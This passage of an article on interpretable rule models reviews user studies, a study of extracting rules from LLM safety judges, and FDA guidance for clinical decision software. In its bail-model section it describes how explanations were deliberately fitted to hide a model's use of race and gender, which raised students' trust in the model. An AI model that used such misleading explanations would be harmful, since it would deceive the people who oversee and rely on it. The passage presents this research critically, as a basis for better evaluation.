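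Every program must also handle missing information. AgentScore counts an item as not met if its value is missing and the software can't estimate it reliably. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call this conservative, but meeting an item always raises the risk score, so a patient who never had a test scores the same on that item as one whose result was normal. The parcel company's program approves an appeal when no other rule settles it.

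Zha and colleagues tried passing such cases to a language model. It handled between 13% and 20% of cases, and accuracy fell on all three production sets, by 1.0, 2.9 and 4.3 points. The model rejected too many appeals, whereas the default suited a company that approves about three quarters of them. In a hospital, a default that is usually right may still be unacceptable for the few patients it fails, so passing such cases to a clinician would be safer.

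A program can do that for patient C, because it can detect that no rule matches. But the 30-year-old with an opioid overdose matches R3 despite barely breathing, so the program has no sign that anything is wrong and can't do the same.

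## What people can do with the rules they are shown

Clinicians can catch errors such as R3's missing lower limit on breathing rate only if they understand the rules they read. Several experiments have measured how well people do this.

### Describing a disease from its rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared readers of their decision set with readers of a Bayesian rule list learned from the same medical records. They recruited 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford and showed each only one of the two models. Each student used the rules to describe, in plain language, the patients with each of two diseases, and answered ten true-or-false questions. Two graders marked the descriptions.

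| Task | Measure | Decision set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Correct | 81% | 17% |
| | Average time, correct answers only | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| | Average length, correct answers only | 31 words | 121 words |
| True-or-false questions | Correct | 97% | 82% |
| | Average time | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |

Students who read the decision list often forgot the conditions that a rule inherits from the rules above it. Some described one disease in terms of another, writing for example that a patient without a lung cancer diagnosis is likely to have depression. Students who read either model sometimes explained only one of several rules for a disease, and those who read the decision set sometimes left out a predicate.

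The grading may have exaggerated the difference. A correct description of a list had to include the conditions inherited from earlier rules, but the published guidelines for graders don't mention the decision set's tie-break. The decision set that Lakkaraju and colleagues print contains conflicts. A 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high enough body mass index matches both its first rule for lung cancer and a rule for diabetes. A complete description of either disease would have to include how the tie-break classifies such patients.

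The true-or-false questions have a similar problem, because they are about sufficient reasons. In one, a patient smokes and has a respiratory illness, and students must decide whether they can be "absolutely sure" the patient has lung cancer. They can't, because the rule also requires an age of at least 50. If the question had added that the patient was 65, the answer would have depended on the tie-break. Lakkaraju and colleagues write that every question had an unambiguous answer, so they presumably avoided such cases or told students how to settle them.

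The results for the descriptions come from a small sample. Lakkaraju and colleagues dropped the answers on which the graders disagreed, about 10 of 94. If the two groups were of similar size, only about seven descriptions of the list were correct, and the average time and length for the list come from those seven. The students already knew how "and", "or" and "else" work in logic, which many clinicians have never studied. The study also did not test finding the label of one fully described patient, the task that suits a list best because the reader can stop at the first match.

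### What slows readers down

Even when people read one decision set well, a designer still needs to know which of its features to keep. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) changed one feature at a time. They wrote decision sets by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants saw the rules, some facts about an alien and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

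Narayanan and colleagues recruited 600 people online, 100 for each combination of three features and two subjects. They excluded those who failed practice questions and analysed 452. The table gives the estimated change in the time people needed to answer correctly.

| Change to the decision set | Food, seconds | Medicine, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more term in the recommendation part of a rule | +1.3 | +1.7 |
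| One more repetition of the input conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| Writing concepts out instead of defining them on their own line | −15.3 | −11.8 |

A new concept is a name for a combination of conditions. In the clinical example, a designer could define "respiratory failure" on one line as fast breathing with low saturation and use that name in later rules. In a study by Narayanan and colleagues, people were faster and more satisfied when the rules repeated the full conditions, although the researchers had expected such definitions to save time.

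Narayanan and colleagues conclude that these changes had little effect on accuracy, but their figures suggest that length did matter. They report weights of −0.012 per extra line for food and −0.017 for medicine. They say the weights come from a logistic regression, but logistic regression weights this close to zero could not be as statistically significant as the paper reports. The weights make sense if they are changes in the share of correct answers. If so, going from two lines to ten, the range tested, lowered accuracy by about 9 points for food and 14 for medicine. Each new concept raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points, perhaps because new concepts forced people to slow down.

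These estimates are less certain than the number of participants suggests. Everyone in an experiment answered the same 10 or 12 questions, and only four questions had any given number of lines, so one confusing question could create a trend.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended the experiments to three tasks in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. The longer version, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), describes people working out the recommendation themselves, verifying one, or deciding whether a change in the facts would alter it. New concepts again mattered more than repeated terms. Learning algorithms usually penalise the number and length of rules, but rules extracted from language models depend heavily on new concepts, such as "distressing imagery", that often have no definition a reader could look up.

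Shorter rules aren't necessarily more convincing. In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) question the common assumption that simpler rule models are always more interpretable, and they examine plausibility separately from understanding. A hospital that picks whichever of two rule sets its clinicians prefer may therefore not get the one they can use most accurately.

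### Rules that leave out race and gender

People can also understand a set of rules perfectly and still be wrong about the model it is meant to explain. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately caused this error, using records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail.

1. They asked 47 law students which of 37 inputs a model should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. Race and gender were the clearest choices to leave out. Earlier jail terms and missed court dates were the most popular to include.
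2. They built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender, and ignored jail terms and missed court dates. It was a two-level decision set with an accuracy of 83%, but most participants would never see its rules.
3. They fitted three explanations to its predictions with a modified version of MUSE. To keep an input out of an explanation, they deleted every candidate condition that mentioned it. To get an input in, they added a reward for using it.
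4. They randomly showed 41 of the students either the model or one explanation, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | used | not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | not used | not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | used | used | 98.9% | 10% |
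| Third explanation | not used | used | 98.2% | 88% |

Students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the third explanation as after seeing the model's own rules. The percentages fit 8 of 9 students trusting it in the first group and 1 of 11 in the second. The exact ratio is unreliable because one more trusting student in the second group would have cut it to 4.9. Still, with groups this small, a difference of that size would arise by chance only about once in a thousand studies.

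The explanation that students trusted least had the highest fidelity of the three, so fidelity can't explain the result. Most of the effect came from leaving out race and gender, since the first explanation already raised trust to 70% without mentioning jail terms or missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but the warning evidently had little effect.

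They prove that even perfect fidelity would not rule out such deception, because two inputs can be perfectly correlated. The mix-up of creatinine and urea was similar but unintended. An ordinary learner that happens to pick the more acceptable of two correlated inputs would mislead people just as much as a dishonest vendor.

The third explanation would not be a fair replacement for the model either. On the test data, its predictions matched the model's for 98.2% of defendants, so a court that used its rules would treat almost everyone as the model did. A student who objects to unequal results, and not only to race as an input, would need to see the results for each group, which the rules alone don't show.

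Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the model. Six other students could use MUSE to request different explanations, including one that described the model's behaviour by race and gender, and only one of the six trusted the model. This is promising, but the group was tiny, and the students had already told the researchers that they were concerned about race and gender. A physician would be less likely to ask about an input that nobody suspects, such as a nail infection in a diabetes model. Showing people the model's actual rules worked about as well and did not depend on them asking the right question.

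### Predicting a safety filter's verdicts

A stricter test of understanding is whether people can predict what the model will do. Gajcin and colleagues ran this test with the rules GloVE extracts from language models that judge whether prompts are harmful. They recruited 18 people from their own organisation, gave one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's rules about words, and asked each person to predict the judge's verdict on ten prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%.

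If the groups were equal in size, the difference amounts to about two of 180 answers. The study had no third group without rules, so it can't show that either kind of explanation helped. Guessing every answer would give about 50% accuracy if the judge called half of the prompts harmful.

The prompts came from XSTest, where the fidelity of GloVE's rules was only 0.74 for Granite Guardian and 0.60 for Llama Guard. Someone who applied the rules perfectly could therefore expect to predict only 74% or 60% of the verdicts. Readers may have done about as well as the rules allowed if the judge in the study was Llama Guard, but they did worse than the rules allowed if it was Granite Guardian. A study could distinguish inaccurate rules from rules that are hard to read by asking people to predict both what the rules imply and what the judge decides.

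Gajcin and colleagues write that participants struggled to understand the explanations, and they attribute this to a trade-off between faithfulness and interpretability. That may be right, but the rules weren't especially faithful on XSTest, and the confusing "despite" clauses could be another cause. Participants still rated GloVE's rules as more useful than GELPE's (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence because it was one of several ratings, and the higher rating did not come with clearly better predictions.

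### Clinicians' decisions

Clinicians usually have their own opinion of a patient before they see a model's advice, so an explanation has to improve a decision that may already be good. Two recent experiments separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice. In the first, reported in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 patients without help, with a suggested dose, and with a suggested dose and an explanation. Their accuracy, measured against an expert panel's recommended doses, improved slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

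The second appears in a 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% with a model's prediction and to 88.5% with a map of the image regions that influenced the prediction. The last increase, about seven of 875 readings, was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so if they saw the same scans each time, some of the improvement could have come from looking again. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

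Both experiments used explanations of opaque models, so they don't show what clinicians would do with a short decision set. Clinicians could check each of its conditions against the patient's record.

Average accuracy can also hide two opposite effects. A good explanation should lead clinicians to accept more correct advice and reject more wrong advice, but a merely reassuring one leads them to accept more of both. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study that deliberately included wrong recommendations and found that explanations made clinicians better overall at telling correct advice from wrong. The review also lists this study among three in which people sometimes relied on the software too much, especially under time pressure or when an explanation seemed very reassuring.

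The correctness of AI advice seems to matter more consistently than whether it comes with an explanation. A 2025 review, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found that the correctness of the advice and clinicians' prior attitude to AI had the most consistent effects. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance, and if it is frequent and they trust the system, they can do worse than they would without it. Only five of the reviewed studies measured performance, decisions and attitudes together, so it is often unclear why an explanation helped or failed.

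Experience may not correct the problem. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Participants only chose whether to give a treatment, a much simpler task than real care, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated. Still, a hospital should look for bad rules deliberately rather than assume that its staff will discover them by watching how patients fare.

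### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device unless the software meets certain legal criteria. Software that supports clinical decisions must meet four criteria to be exempt. The last requires that the software be intended to let a health care professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the recommendation. The FDA can oversee software that fails this criterion as a device, but the failure does not ban the software.

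The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from 6 January. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends giving clinicians the following:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data and the results of validation;
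- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. In September 2026, the FDA's page for the document, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), still listed the January version as final. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments, including on how to monitor such devices after release.

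One of the guidance's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases and reported its overall performance. The software falls short because clinicians can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

A decision set can easily supply much of the information the FDA recommends giving clinicians, since the matching rule names the inputs and thresholds. Its developers would still have to describe the data and the validation, and warn about missing values. Even a short checklist would not meet the recommendation if it counted a missing test as normal without warning clinicians.

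The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, even if its rules are readable, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It also warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. According to National Law Review, the FDA now treats urgency mainly as part of this criterion and has removed most of the earlier language that made urgent software fail a different one. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device even if a nurse could check its three rules in seconds.

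The recommendations for this criterion do not include a test of whether the variables a developer names are the ones the software uses. If the bail model were clinical software, the third explanation would list sensible inputs, and nearly all clinicians might accept it. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability tests. These tests would be more informative if they included wrong recommendations and recorded how many clinicians rejected them, because asking clinicians about trust would favour the misleading rules.
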